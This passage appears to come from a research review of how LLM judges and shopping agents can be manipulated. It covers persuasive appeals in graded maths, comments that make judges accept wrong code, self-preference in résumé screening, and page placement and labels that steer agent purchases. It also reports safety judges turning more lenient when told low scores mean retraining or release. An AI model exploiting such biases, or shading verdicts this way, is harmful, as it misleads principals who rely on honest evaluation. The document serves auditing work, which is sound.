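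An adversary who doesn't know which model the principal uses would do best to rely on length, the most dependable of these preferences. To find the others, the adversary needs access to the same judge.

### Why style control removed so little

Yang and colleagues also tested style control, the statistical correction that subtracts the part of a score explained by length and formatting. It can be written as

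s′ = s − Σ β_j × (f_j − m_j)

where s is the judge's score, f_j is the amount of feature j in the answer, m_j is the average amount across all answers, and β_j comes from a regression of scores on features. If each extra 100 words adds 0.2 points on average, an answer 150 words longer than the rest loses 0.3 points.

On AlpacaEval, the edited answers led the originals by 2.19 points both before and after the correction. On Arena-Hard, the correction reduced their lead from 2.41 to 2.19 points. In pairwise judging, the lead hardly changed. A more flexible correction, which used all 18 features and allowed for nonlinear relationships, did little better.

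Yang and colleagues conclude that the edits exploit subtler preferences than the correction can measure. That must be part of the explanation, because counting words and headers can't detect an irrelevant anecdote. But style control corrects only for a judge's average preference, so it could fail even if the adversary only padded its answers. Suppose padding raises the scores of half the answers by one point and lowers the rest by one point. The regression then gives length a coefficient of zero and the correction subtracts nothing, yet an adversary who submits whichever version of each answer scores higher gains half a point on average.

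The correction is still useful for its original purpose, which is to compare chatbots whose developers have not searched for what the judge likes.

### Persuasive wording in maths grading

Adding an appeal for marks to a maths solution doesn't correct its errors, so it shouldn't raise its score. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used this to test 14 judge models on problems from six benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors, people checked that the reasoning could be followed, and the judges scored each solution from 0 to 5. The researchers then added one of seven kinds of appeal to each solution and had the judges score it again.

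Hwang and colleagues give detailed results for four of the judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Four judges and six benchmarks make 24 cases for each appeal. Their reported averages cover only the cases in which the score rose, so the table also includes the average over all 24, calculated from their results. The changes are percentages of the original score.

| Appeal | Average where the score rose | Average over all cases | Benchmarks where GPT-4o's score rose |
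|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the judge's past verdicts | +3.6% | +3.2% | 4 of 6 |
| The author's effort deserves something in return | +2.3% | +2.2% | 5 of 6 |
| The judge's own values favour the solution | +2.3% | +1.8% | 2 of 6 |
| An expert approved the solution | +2.5% | +1.5% | 1 of 6 |
| Flattery | +1.2% | +0.4% | 1 of 6 |
| Most people agree with the solution | +1.4% | −0.7% | 0 of 6 |
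| Pity | +0.9% | −1.0% | 1 of 6 |

The last two appeals, to majority support and to pity, backfired on average. When a solution claimed majority support, GPT-4o lowered its scores by between 2.6% and 6.5% on all six benchmarks. The appeal to pity may have failed because it admitted that the solution might have limitations. An adversary who picks an appeal without testing it could easily lose marks.

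Even the most effective appeal raised scores by only 3.2% on average, or about 0.1 points on a typical score of 3.5. The largest single rise was from 3.88 to 4.19, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. The judges' general leniency was a bigger problem. Without any appeal, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the faulty solutions average scores of 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5, which is more than partial credit can easily explain.

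Combining two appeals raised scores more than using one. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the strongest pair (consistency and the judge's own values) raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, compared with 1.6% to 3.4% for consistency alone. This pair was the best of 21, so its figures are probably somewhat too high, but scores rose on every benchmark.

Hwang and colleagues also ran a pairwise test with the same judge on 100 problems. The consistency appeal raised the win rate of the edited solutions from 36% to 42%, mostly by turning ties into wins. A six-point change on 100 problems is weak evidence. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant to the appeals, more of which worked on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 than on the 8-billion-parameter version.

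### Superficial changes to code

The effects are larger when models judge computer code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to beginners' programming contests in five languages, with 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each. Six models judged whether each program did what the task required, without running it. The researchers then made six kinds of change that didn't affect what the program did, such as adding a comment, renaming the variables or inserting a function that the program never uses.

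An adversary cares about how often the judge accepts a wrong program. The table gives these rates for Python, calculated from the accuracy figures that Moon and colleagues report.

| Judge | Unedited | With a comment claiming the code is correct | With long random variable names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 49% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 48% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 35% | 31% |
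| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 42% | 18% |

Adding a two-word comment raised judges' acceptance of wrong programs by 12 to 25 percentage points. A comment attributing the code to an expert had a much smaller effect, raising acceptance for some judges and lowering it for others.

The long random names are harder for people to read, so clarity can't explain why the judges prefer them. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, random names as short as two letters made the judge more generous, and longer names increased the effect.

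Overall accuracy can hide this kind of bias. Llama 3.1 70B normally rejected about half of the correct Python programs. The comment made it accept many more of them, but also more than twice as many incorrect ones, and its overall accuracy still rose from 66% to 71%. An auditor therefore has to report separately how often the judge rejects correct programs and how often it accepts incorrect ones.

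Verbosity bias also appeared in code. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 37% to 53%. The average wrong program grew from about 370 characters to almost 2,000.

Some changes only lowered acceptance. When a comment misdescribed the task, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs fell by more than 20 points in each of C++, Python, Java and JavaScript. Comments in which the author claimed to be a beginner usually lowered acceptance too. No one trying to win would add these comments, but a beginner who honestly mentions their inexperience can have a correct program rejected because of it.

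Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging the Python programs. This reduced the effect of the correctness comment on wrong programs from 11.7 to 6.7 points, but average accuracy on unedited code fell from 72% to 67%. If a principal has real tests, running the code is a better check than asking a judge to read it.

### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

All the edits so far change the text being judged. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) kept the answers the same and changed the judge's instructions. Three judge models each labelled 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under neutral instructions. They then repeated the task with each of three notices, which stated that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users, for a total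 of 18,240 judgements.

On the two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, the largest shift came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With the notice about release, it labelled 23.3% of subtly harmful HarmBench answers unsafe, down from 33.1%. Gupta and colleagues had expected this notice to make judges stricter.

They report average shifts towards leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 points across both benchmarks, depending on the judge and the notice. Averaging their detailed results with equal weight for each kind of answer gives smaller shifts of 0.3 to 2.6 points. Of the 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, kind of answer and notice, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 moved towards strictness and 10 did not change.

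Most of the evidence comes from HarmBench, where 30 combinations became more lenient and 3 became stricter. On WildGuard, 16 became more lenient and 13 became stricter, which gives little support for a general tendency toward leniency.

Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for any mention of the consequences and found none in 4,560 judgements. This would fit the earlier evidence that explanations omit what influenced a verdict, but the search may have failed. Its terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful text.

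The study didn't test such notices inside an answer, where an applicant or seller could put them. Only those who set up the judge, such as a company evaluating its own product, could exploit the bias as tested.

### Training against a judge's scores

A developer can exploit a judge's preferences without intending to. In one common training method, a judge model compares a chatbot's answers, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers like the winners. If the judge favours length or italics, training reinforces these along with any real quality that the judge detects. This resembles BITE's search, but it involves far more attempts and changes the chatbot's habits instead of a single answer. *Style Outweighs Substance* compares judges' preferences with more concrete measures of a model's improvement and finds that the two do not correlate. A higher score from the judge used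 in training is therefore poor evidence of a better chatbot, and a principal who relies on it is misled. An auditor should test the chatbot with measures that were not used in its training.

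## Testing whether a judge favours text written by its own model

An applicant who guesses which model an employer uses to screen applications can have the same model write the application. This works if the judge has a self-preference, meaning it prefers text written by itself or a related model over other text of equal quality. Unlike a search for the best style edits, this tactic takes one request to a chatbot and no access to the judge. It also looks innocent, because many applicants ask a chatbot for help.

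### A hiring experiment with matched résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested nine models on 2,245 résumés. Job seekers in 24 occupations had written them on LiveCareer, a résumé-building site, before language models were widely used.

The researchers removed the summary, a candidate's short self-description, from each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. They asked for 30 to 80 words, roughly the range of the middle half of the human summaries, so that length would not decide the result. The same model then acted as the judge. It saw the human summary and its own in random order, without the rest of the résumé, and chose the stronger candidate.

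The simplest measure of bias here is statistical parity, a term from research on fairness. It is the difference

P(chosen | judge's model wrote it) − P(chosen | someone else wrote it)

and it is zero for a judge that chooses both kinds of text equally often. In a pair, one probability is w and the other is 1 − w, so the difference is 2w − 1. Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries, by between 26 and 98 points. They therefore chose them in 63% to 99% of pairs.

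A gap of this kind is no evidence of bias if the model simply writes better summaries. The equal-opportunity measure deals with this by counting only the summaries that deserved to win:

P(chosen | judge's model wrote it, better) − P(chosen | someone else wrote it, better)

Suppose human readers prefer the model's summary in 20 pairs and the person's summary in 10. If the judge agrees with them on 19 of the 20 and 2 of the 10, its score is 95% − 20%, or 75 percentage points. A judge that erred at the same rate in both groups would score zero.

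Xu and colleagues estimated this measure in two ways. One was a conditional logit with a coefficient β for the judge's own authorship, alongside controls for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. For two summaries that match on all the controls, the measure is

exp(β)/(1 + exp(β)) − 1/(1 + exp(β))

GPT-4o had a coefficient of 2.305, and exp(2.305) is about 10, so it would be about ten times as likely to choose its own summary as the person's. It would choose its own 91% of the time (10/11) and the person's 9% of the time. The study's figure of 82% is the difference between these in percentage points, not a relative increase in likelihood.

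The other estimate used 18 people, who each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when people preferred the human-written one.

Neither method fully separates bias from quality, because the judge was given only the summaries. In the study's published example, the human summary mentions a friendly attitude and skill with customers, while GPT-4o's version adds a degree, two languages and four previous jobs. A judge asked to compare skills and experience has good reason to choose the second. The human raters could open the full résumé, so they could excuse a summary that left out a fact they could find there.

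A second experiment is fairer because the models polished the human summary instead of writing a new one, and were told to keep every claim and add none. The table gives the gap in points for both experiments, calculated from the study's coefficients.

| Judge | New summary against human | Polished summary against human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
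| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

When GPT-4o could no longer add facts, its gap fell by 33 points, so content probably accounted for much of its apparent self-preference. With the remaining gap of 49 points, it still chose its own version three times as often as the alternative. Some of that remaining preference may be justified by clearer writing. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton in which software that improved job seekers' writing also increased hiring.

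### Its own text, or any model's text?

Guessing which model will judge an application helps the applicant only if that model prefers its own text to other models' text. The hiring study tested this with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and the results were much less consistent. Before any controls, GPT-4o preferred its own new summaries to Llama's by 45 points, but it preferred DeepSeek's to its own by 39 points. DeepSeek preferred its own summaries to the other two models'.

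Averaging how much each judge in a pair prefers its own text cancels any preference they share for one model's text. With polished summaries and the study's controls, Llama preferred its own version to GPT-4o's by 33 points. GPT-4o also preferred Llama's version, by 25 points, so its preference for its own counts as −25. The part due to authorship is the average, (33 − 25)/2, or 4 points. The same calculation gives 1 point for GPT-4o and DeepSeek and 7 for DeepSeek and Llama.

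The average for new summaries is 2 points with the controls and 16 without them. Since the controls measure style, they may remove part of a real self-preference along with differences in quality. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, but even 16 points is much smaller than the gaps between model-written and human-written summaries.

### From paired choices to shortlists

Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists to see how the bias would affect applicants. Each pool held ten summaries, one written by a human and one by the judge for each of five candidates, and the judge picked four. They ran the simulation 30 times for each of the 24 occupations with each of three judges. On average, applicants who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

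The study gives no formula for these percentages. If 60% is a relative difference, the average shortlist had about 2.5 judge-written summaries and 1.5 human ones. If it is a difference in shares of the shortlist, like the study's other measures, the averages were 3.2 and 0.8. An auditor who repeats the simulation should report the counts.

The pools contained no summaries by other models, so the result shows how much applicants gain by using the judge's model instead of writing unaided, but not how much they gain by choosing the judge's model over another. The measured advantage would shrink as more applicants used a model.

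Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced the gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 30 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek-V3. Taking a majority vote with the two smallest Llama models reduced the gaps further, to 30, 23 and 29 points respectively.

Random voting by the two small models could explain most of the improvement. If they had flipped coins, they would have overruled the main judge a quarter of the time and halved its gap, from 82 to 41 points for GPT-4o. Random votes would also make the panel worse at recognising a strong candidate, and Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

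### A shared taste for model-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested the preference for model-written text in settings other than hiring. Language models chose between two items whose descriptions were of the same product, research paper or film. A human had written one description and a model the other.

All five models in the study favoured products with model-written descriptions. They chose the product with GPT-4's description 77% to 95% of the time and the one with GPT-3.5's description 55% to 76% of the time. People chose these products only 36% and 29% of the time, respectively.

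The comparison with human choices gives much weaker evidence of bias for research papers than for products. In the 2024 preprint *AI-AI Bias*, research assistants chose the paper with GPT-4's abstract 60% of the time, or 65% when "no preference" answers are excluded. Seven of eight judge models chose it 70% to 82% of the time. Laurito and colleagues consider the product result a clear case of bias but the paper result inconclusive, because GPT-4 may write better abstracts. They also call the human sample small and preliminary.

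The five models both wrote and judged, so the data can also show whether each one preferred its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 choices and fitted the equation

y = m + a + b + g × own

Here y is how often a judge chose a writer's text over the human version, m is the overall average, a is the writer's appeal to all judges, and b is the judge's general preference for model-written text. The variable "own" is 1 when the judge and the writer are the same model and 0 otherwise, so g is the judge's extra preference for text written by its own model.

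For products, judges chose their own model's text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, a difference (g) of 1.3 points. The difference was −1.0 points for papers and 5.4 for films. The pooled estimate is 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Żatuchin estimates that the data had a 97% chance of revealing a true difference of 5 points, so a large difference is unlikely for these five models, all from 2024 or earlier. He runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the question bears on its business.

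Position bias can distort this kind of test. The order of the options determined 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about product descriptions it had written, compared with 26% for other models' descriptions. Its raw results appeared to show a 19.5-point bias against its own text, but among the choices that stayed the same in both orders, it favoured its own text by 1.9 points.

A matrix from an earlier study by Tan and colleagues gave a much larger premium of 14.8 points. In that study, models answered questions using one passage from a search and one that a model had written. Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage repeats what the model already believes, so the model may prefer the passage because it agrees with those beliefs rather than because the model wrote it.

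### Separating self-preference from quality

A strong judge may rank its own answer above another model's because its own answer is right. Żatuchin's review cites work by Chen, Wei and colleagues which found that, on questions with checkable answers, most of strong judges' self-preference was justified because their answers were correct. For other questions, the auditor needs an outside measure of quality.

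Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human ratings. Nine models answered 596 questions and summarisation tasks, and three trained raters and the same nine models scored every answer on up to six qualities. In simplified form, their regression is

s = c + b × h + g × own + f × family

where s is the judge's score, h the average human score, c the judge's leniency and b how closely it follows the human raters. The coefficient g is the bonus for its own answers, and f the bonus for answers by other models from the same developer. If b is 0.8 and g is 0.25, and c is zero, two answers that people rate 0.5 get 0.65 from the model that wrote the answer and 0.40 from the judge when another developer's model wrote it.

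The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus. Two older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source. The bonuses were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gap between GPT-4o's and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores was about the same size, so changing the judge could change which of them ranked first.

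Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, replace the human raters with two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scored answers by 20 models to 100 questions, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones. Its self-preference is

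R_own − R_base

where R_own is the share of these pairs in which it chose its own answer in both orders. R_base is the same share for a designated answer in pairs written by two other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, which gives a self-preference of 30.7 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, so it disfavoured its own answers by 22.9 points. Altogether, eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to zero.

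Seven of the 20 models were poor judges, picking a clearly better answer less than 80% of the time. Of the other 13, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points and four disfavoured themselves by more than 8 points.

*Play Favorites* suggests that strong models tend to favour their own text, while Yang and colleagues find that some do and others mark it down. No model appears in both studies, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could easily differ. Both studies find that small Llama models tend to mark their own text down.

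Their methods also err in different ways. Human ratings are noisy, and the three raters in *Play Favorites* agreed only moderately after correcting for chance. A regression that uses noisy ratings to control for quality corrects too little, so a model that writes better answers can appear biased towards itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and found a similar pattern when they replaced the human scores with scores from models in other families.

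The result in the study by Yang and colleagues depends on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate as equal. If they overrate Claude's answers, Claude is right to reject those answers. The baseline also corrects for less than the researchers claim. It counts every pair of other models' answers from both sides, so it equals half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently. This corrects for position bias, but a judge that both favours and writes long answers will still appear to prefer its own.

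Keeping the text fixed and changing the judge avoids some of these problems. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and seven of the eight still did so without a marking guide. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for wrong answers by a similar model. Hard questions lead to errors in both cases, so only the extra votes for its own answers count as self-preference. According to Żatuchin, about half of previously reported cases still showed self-preference under this test.

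The result also depends on whose text the judge's own is compared with. Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own polished summaries over human ones by 69 points in the hiring study, but Yang and colleagues found that it disfavoured its own answers by 15 points against those of other models. Both results can be true if the model favours model-written text over human text, and other models' text over its own.

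### Why a judge might favour its own text

A judge may favour its own writing because it recognises it. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng in which models that were better at identifying their own text also favoured it more. This is only a correlation, and two later studies in Żatuchin's review found no consistent self-recognition across ten models.

Labels can affect a judge's scores even when recognition doesn't. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who had made a selection. Judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found, by contrast, that revealing the model's identity reduced the bias in medical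 answers by about 8%, so hiding authorship does very little against the bias there.

A second explanation is familiarity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of n words or word fragments, it is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave each one before seeing it. If every p is 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Text that a model wrote usually has low perplexity for that model. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, whom Żatuchin cites, found that judges give higher scores to low-perplexity text whoever wrote it. In another study he cites, rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. This supports familiarity as a cause, though the rewriting may also have removed real differences in clarity.

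Familiarity would also explain why judges favour related models. Models from one developer often share training data, and a developer may train a new model on another model's answers. Researchers call the resulting bias preference leakage, because the judge's preferences pass into the model it later scores. Li and colleagues found that judges favoured models related to them in either way. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that Claude and GPT judges favoured models from their own family, but found no such bias in Llama or Mistral judges.

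*Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates favouritism towards related models by never having a judge score its own answers. Żatuchin reports that judges from four model families still favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the bonus for related models' answers was about as large as the bonus for the judge's own. The product, paper and film data show no such effect, but they contain only one pair of related models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which is too few to rule it out.

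A developer can exploit preference leakage by training a chatbot on answers from the model that will judge it. The chatbot's answers then suit the judge without any editing. An auditor who checks only whether the judge and the chatbot are the same model would miss this, so the audit also needs to establish where the chatbot's training data came from.

### When the applicant does not know the judge

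An applicant gains by having a model write the application, even without knowing which model will judge it. In the product data, descriptions by the five models beat human ones about 78% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if the two were evenly matched. If correctly guessing the judge adds 1.9 points and five judges are equally likely, a guess adds about 0.4 points on average. Hiding the judge's name therefore offers little protection against model-written text.

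An adversary may do best with text from a model other than the judge's own. In the hiring study's raw results for new summaries, every judge that compared text by DeepSeek-V3 with text by another model preferred DeepSeek's. An applicant judged by GPT-4o would have done better with a summary written by DeepSeek-V3 than with one written by GPT-4o. A model whose writing most judges like is both easier for an adversary to find and more useful than the judge's own model.

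To test a particular system, an auditor can have several models polish the same human texts without changing the facts. Several judges, including the principal's, should then compare the polished versions in both orders. A judge's extra preference for text polished by its own model is the preference that remains after accounting for how much the judges generally like each model's text and for each judge's general taste.

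Adding models makes a premium easier to detect than adding trials does. Żatuchin calculates that five models with 3,000 trials for each combination of writer and judge would detect a 5-point premium 85% of the time. Eight models with 200 trials for each combination would detect it 86% of the time, with 12,800 trials in total instead of 75,000. These figures are for the average premium across all the judges, so a claim about the principal's own judge needs a separate interval.

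It is less certain that real applicants deliberately exploit this bias than that doing so works. Xu and colleagues cite surveys showing that job seekers use ChatGPT and employers use AI, so the same model probably writes and screens some applications by coincidence. But their shortlists are simulated, and they did not observe anyone choosing a model to match an employer's. If applicants are willing to say which model they used, an employer could look for the bias by testing whether its judge's scores predict interview results equally well for applications written with help from different models.

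## Testing whether placement and labels decide what an agent buys

An online shop decides where each product appears on the page and which ones carry labels such as "sponsored". If these choices affect what a shopping agent buys, the shop can steer purchases without changing any listings, and charge sellers for it. ACES, the mock shop where Allouah and colleagues tested the new mousepad title, also measures these effects.

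### How the mock shop works

ACES shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and instructions to pick a good product for a typical person, explain the choice and add the product to the cart. The shop has no separate product pages, so the agent sees everything it needs on one screen.

The products are real Amazon listings from eight categories, including toothpaste, office lamps and washing machines. Each category's page had 500 random versions, which differed in the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Each price was multiplied by a factor that was usually between 0.55 and 1.8. One to four random products had a "Sponsored" label, one of the others had an "Overall Pick" label, and another had a notice that only a few were left.

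Allouah and colleagues then fitted a conditional logit for each of three agents: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They left out models that reason at length before answering, because shoppers would find them slow. Developers have since released several newer generations, so the effect sizes may be out of date. In a later poster that includes GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Allouah and colleagues report effects in the same directions.

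### Choices with one right answer

ACES also tests whether an agent can find the clearly best option among eight listings that are identical except for price or rating. The table shows how often each agent chose the wrong one. Picking at random would fail 87.5% of the time.

| Agent | One price 1% lower | One price 10% lower | One rating 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
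| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

According to their explanations, the agents sometimes failed because they overlooked the difference. In other cases they noticed the better offer but rejected it, for example because they assumed the lower price was a display error or preferred the "standard" one.

These mistakes cost the shopper little, since missing a 1% discount in 9.3% of purchases raises the average bill by about 0.1%. They hurt the seller who cut the price more, because it gives up 1% of its revenue per sale and still loses almost one sale in ten to an identical product.

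Allouah and colleagues conclude that agents make fewer errors when all the prices vary, but this was true only of the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 and not of Claude Sonnet 4, which did worse. Claude Sonnet 4 missed the cheapest product in 8.3% of trials when prices differed by small random amounts and in 4.3% when they differed widely.

When the instructions named a budget, a colour or a brand that only one product matched, the three newest agents made no mistakes, except that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the wrong colour 3.8% of the time.

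### What a place on the page is worth

If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would buy the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4%, instead of 12.5% each. These shares are calculated from the model's coefficients, which are 1.045 for the top row and 1.122 for the first column, while the other columns hardly differ from each other. The top-left place has a term of exp(1.045 + 1.122), or 8.7, and the bottom-right place has a term of 1, out of a total of 23.4 for all eight places. A rerun in late September 2025 gave almost the same shares, 37.5% and 4.0%.

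The table gives the predicted shares for all three agents, calculated from the August estimates.

| Place | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
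| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three agents favour the top row, but the best position within it depends on the agent. A seller who pays for the top-left corner gets the best position for GPT-4.1 but the worst in the top row for Claude Sonnet 4. A shop that can tell which agent is visiting could rearrange the page to match that agent's preferences.

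Allouah and colleagues calculate that a product that moves up from the bottom row could cost 113% more and Claude Sonnet 4 would still choose it as often. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger figures are rough, because few prices in the experiment came close to doubling.

The predicted shares for identical products are also extrapolations, since the products in this experiment differed in many ways, and such predictions can be far off. GPT-4.1's coefficient for ratings implies that a lead of 0.1 stars would raise a product's share from 12.5% to 25% among otherwise identical listings. In the tests with one right answer, GPT-4.1 chose the better-rated product 85% of the time. An obvious advantage can apparently outweigh position when nothing else differs, so position probably matters most when the products are hard to compare. An auditor should test pages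 like those the agent will encounter in use.

### Labels and other nudges

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a text list to see whether the effects depended on the visual page. The agent received the eight products as structured data without images, as it might from a shop's programming interface. The table shows how each label changes the chance that the agent chooses a product it would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for the scarcity notice are calculated from the study's coefficients.

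| Label | Format | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | Page | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Sponsored | Text list | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| Overall Pick | Page | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Overall Pick | Text list | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| Only a few left | Page | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Only a few left | Text list | 5.4% | 7.0% | 5.5% |

The endorsement had a much larger effect in the text list, perhaps because the list gives each label its own field, while the page shows it as a small badge. Moving agents from web pages to data feeds could therefore make them easier to steer with labels.

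Advertising can still increase a product's share despite the "sponsored" penalty, because an advertiser usually also gets a better place. If an advertisement moves a product from the bottom row to the top, its share with GPT-4.1 rises from 10% to about 20%, even with the label. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the penalty cancels most of the benefit, and the share rises only to 11%.

Trusting an endorsement is reasonable if the shop gives it to good products. ACES assigned the label at random, so it carried no information, but the agents could not know this. A shop could exploit this trust by giving the label to whichever product earns it the most profit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an Overall Pick label offsets a 138% price increase, so the shop could direct purchases to a much more expensive product.

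Ratings also have a strong effect. An extra 0.1 stars raised a product's share from 10% to 20.3% with GPT-4.1 and to about 16% with the other two models. Most shoppers want an agent to consider ratings, but giving them this much weight also rewards sellers who can inflate them.

The scarcity notice, a familiar way to hurry human shoppers, did not increase sales to these agents. On the page, its effect was too small to distinguish from chance with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and it lowered sales with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the text list, it lowered sales with all three.

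Other nudges may work better. In consumer choice experiments reported in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026), agents' decisions shifted predictably and substantially. The paper describes agents as strongly biased choosers, even though they lack the cognitive limits that shape human biases.

ACES did not test defaults, such as a pre-ticked delivery option. An auditor can test them the same way, by randomly choosing which option is ticked and recording how often the agent keeps it.

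### Telling the agent to ignore position

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to be influenced by position. Allouah and colleagues tried this, and in another version they added that the user was price-sensitive. The table shows how large a price increase a place in the top row would offset under each set of instructions, calculated from the September 2025 estimates for the visual page.

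| Agent | Usual instructions | Ignore position | Ignore position, user is price-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 23% | None |

Telling the agent to ignore position left most of the bias in place. With GPT-4.1, the top-left place's predicted share fell only from 37.5% to 35%. Allouah and colleagues also report no significant change in position effects for Claude Sonnet 4, but in their results the model's top-row coefficient fell from 1.25 to 1.04, a drop of about three standard errors, which suggests a modest change.

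Mentioning that the user was price-sensitive had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1's response to price became almost six times as strong, so a small discount was enough to outweigh a better position. The Overall Pick label also stopped having a detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Some position bias remained in the coefficients, as Allouah and colleagues stress. GPT-4.1 would still choose the top-left product 26% of the time if all eight were identical.

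The instruction that provided this protection also made the agents give less weight to ratings. The rating coefficient fell by 45% for GPT-4.1 and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instruction would suit a shopper who mainly wants a low price, but it could lead others to worse products.

Instructions can also change effects they were not meant to change. The request to ignore position also told the agents to consider title, price, ratings, reviews "and perhaps tags". With that request, the Overall Pick endorsement raised a 10% share to about 27% for GPT-4.1 in the text list, compared with 56% under the usual instructions. An auditor therefore has to repeat all the measurements after any change to an agent's instructions, including those the change did not target.

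Position bias persisted in the text list, so it does not come only from how the models process images. With the usual instructions and identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the first of eight places in 30% of its purchases and the last in 4%. GPT-4.1 would choose them in 27% and 9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured only the third place, but the researchers ran a fifth as many trials with it as with the others, so they could have missed smaller effects.

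### Why a preference may not last

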